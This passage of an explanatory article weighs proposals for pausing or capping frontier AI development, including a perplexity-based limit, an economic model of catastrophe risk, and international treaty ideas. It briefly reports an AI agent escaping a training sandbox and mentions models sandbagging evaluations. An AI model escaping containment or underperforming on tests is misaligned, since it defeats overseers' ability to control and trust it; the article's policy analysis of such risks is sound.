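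His second principle blurs the distinction. A government that can block a training run because it is dangerous can impose a pause. If the law also set the threshold and the restart condition, it would be a conditional pause commitment that bound every company. No US law in force goes that far. Such a law would also solve the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a statute are not conspiring with one another.

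Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a conditional pause, although its supporters also call it pacing. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

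Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, which is a change of view. In 2023, they and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

They also say that OpenAI acted alone "at a real competitive cost" when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. The pause came after an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. They argue that shared rules would keep a cautious company from falling behind.

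They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A language model reads text one fragment at a time and gives each possible next fragment a probability. If it always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Researchers usually plot the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here would be about 2.1. A lower loss means better prediction.

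Pachocki's idea is for companies to individually adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Adopting the limits individually may help with competition law. The promise has a test and a restart condition. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

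Perplexity has advantages over the worded thresholds in company frameworks. It is a number, and researchers can measure it before anyone has taught the model to refuse questions or pursue goals, so sandbagging is probably less of a problem. It should also work better than a limit on computing power. A member of METR's staff, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which such a limit would miss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

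In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after initial training, but argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that a loss limit would be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, since that would be the way to improve a model without reaching the limit.

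The last of these is the most worrying, because reinforcement learning was the kind of training OpenAI had to pause after the Hugging Face break-in. A company could also game the measurement by excluding the sort of text used in it from initial training, then teaching the same material afterwards.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared published models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on a general index of capability rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best published models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most. The effect could well be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve initial training would spend more on everything else. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' unpublished models.

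Caputo (2025) warned of this weakness in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, arguing that laws based on the scale of initial training would become less effective as companies gained more from letting models reason for longer. Caputo also cited evidence that gains from initial training might be stalling. But both companies' training losses have kept falling, so a limit on initial training would still have some effect, though not enough to be the only limit.

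There is also no obvious way to convert perplexity into distance from human ability, the quantity Altman and Brockman want to limit. Someone would have to choose a threshold and defend it. Nuclear regulators could set limits on coolant pressure more easily because engineers knew at what pressure the pipes would burst.

### What different rules would do

Suppose the companies did agree, or a law made them. Economists have started to work out which rule they should want. In November 2026, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The chance of catastrophe per month, which here means humans permanently losing control of AI, is

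hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down reduces the danger from steps in any one month but not over the whole journey, and it adds months of running dangerous models. It therefore helps mainly if the company learns something in the meantime.

In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

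Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, catastrophe would arrive in about 11 days on average. To bring the danger down to the ceiling, S must reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, S would grow by about 0.236 a month and reach that level in 17.2 months. The project can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. So if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the example assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can keep both of the regulator's promises.

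Gan then considers a plan in which the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the scheduled research now takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and at that level it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and Anthropic's cash and credit would cover only about two years of its operating expenses, so it would run out of money before then. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder plan with seven and a half months of learning also leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

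In the model, three-quarters of the danger from full-speed development falls in the last three months, and a pause is worth less the later it starts. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that starts after month 15.9 makes catastrophe more likely, because the company is holding a dangerous AI system and has little left to protect. A tripwire that waits for unmistakable danger would fire around then. Pausing at the very beginning isn't always best either. If stronger AI systems make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of early findings go out of date, the best time for a year-long pause is month 9.2. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

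Gan also compares rules across ten versions of the safety technology and sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule.

| Rule | What a regulator must observe | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | What each block of computing power is used for | 15 to 71 points lower |
| A year's pause in capability research, with the freed power going to safety | That capability research has stopped and the safety research is real | 21 to 68 points lower |
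| Using only older models for AI research | Which model the researchers are using | Between 36 points lower and 12 higher |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Between 74 points lower and 24 higher |

Rules that move computing power into safety research early do best. The ceiling, which most resembles a company's risk threshold, has the widest range and is the hardest to check. It also has no fixed length. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling would delay some milestones by 25 months, and a rival would have gone past long before then. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the rule about older models, for which the AI Futures Project uses nine months as an example.

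Gan acknowledges the model's limits. The figures are one group's judgments, and the example uses a risk of 75 percent, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The model assumes that everyone obeys the rule, that computing power grows at the same pace whatever happens, and that assessors can measure the hazard. It treats the foreign rival only as a deadline. All these results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which no one has measured.

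### Agreements between countries

A mutual commitment among American companies still leaves out China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a paper by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would include it. Countries would agree on an amount of computing power above which a developer needs close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would supply most of the six parts of a commitment, including the power to halt, but the United States and China would have to let an international body pause AI development at their most valuable companies.

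Inspectors would find frontier data centres more easily than nuclear inspectors find hidden enrichment plants. A hidden enrichment plant might draw less than 100 kilowatts, while a data centre for training frontier models draws hundreds of megawatts and needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Finding out what the machines are doing is harder. Gan cites research suggesting that observers can tell training from serving customers, but reinforcement learning blurs the line because a model spends much of that training generating answers, as it does when serving customers. Safety research is even harder to tell from capability research. Inspectors would also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders checked before its launch differed from the one OpenAI released, and they suggest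 comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

A treaty could borrow the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal. For AI, it would be the time a country needs to reach a forbidden capability after it leaves the treaty. A rough calculation from Gan's equations puts breakout time at 18 months at the start of the period. If countries stop capability research for a year but keep adding chips at the usual rate, a country that then leaves needs only about 11 months, because it restarts with four times the computing power. After a two-year pause, it needs about six and a half. The longer such a treaty lasted, the less warning anyone would get when it broke down. Negotiators would have to cap chips as well as research, as the Iran deal capped centrifuges and the uranium stockpile.

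Actual talks are nowhere near this. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The hotline could carry the notification in the third step of coordinated pausing, although neither country has to stop anything when it receives one. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposes a more methodical approach, with common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, led by the United States. Common measurements would be useful even without a treaty, because two governments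 can't agree on a limit if they measure it differently.

### Would China catch up?

Without a treaty, the usual objection to any American pause is that it gives China time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that this worry was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and Chinese companies to hold back from building large language models for fear of the Communist Party. The last of these expectations now looks wrong. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project now puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

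It also estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. If that is right, the leader could pause for two or three months and stay ahead, but not for two years. Much of the argument about China is about how long a pause would last, which is a good reason to set a maximum length in the commitment.

Amodei's answer is to widen America's lead over China first. Stanton reports that he would combine domestic regulation with strict controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection for model weights. These measures would give American companies time to be careful. They may also make his third step harder, since China has less reason to join an agreement with a country that is working to keep it behind, and a treaty that froze the current ranking would benefit only the leader.

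### Who would choose the limits?

Another objection is that the leading companies would use a mutual commitment to protect themselves, as a cartel does. If they all stop at the same level, they keep their customers and no longer have to pay for the next training run. Alaga and Schuett add that a leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, but they hope that open testing and whistleblowers would make this too risky.

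A ceiling on capability hurts the leading company most, because the others can keep improving until they reach it. An industry-wide freeze preserves the existing order, and so does an expensive safety requirement that only the richest companies can meet. A shared ceiling with published tests is therefore a less suspicious proposal from OpenAI or Anthropic than a freeze would be. Investors should still notice that a new company could never overtake either company under such a ceiling.

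A more basic complaint is that companies would again be writing their own limits. The six signatories of the White House Accord are already writing the standards that auditors will check them against. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the limit would be set, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be, and companies negotiating among themselves would be tempted to set the first limit just beyond the models they were about to release. Altman and Brockman reply that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't propose a way to make that decision.

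Amodei accepts the complaint more fully. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he writes that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, because a single company that doesn't restrain itself can endanger everyone. In practice, a voluntary agreement lapses as soon as one serious competitor stays out of it, since the others agreed to stop only if everybody did. A law avoids this problem within its own jurisdiction. Until there is one, the companies could keep setting their own limits, which would be more convincing if an outsider chose the threshold.
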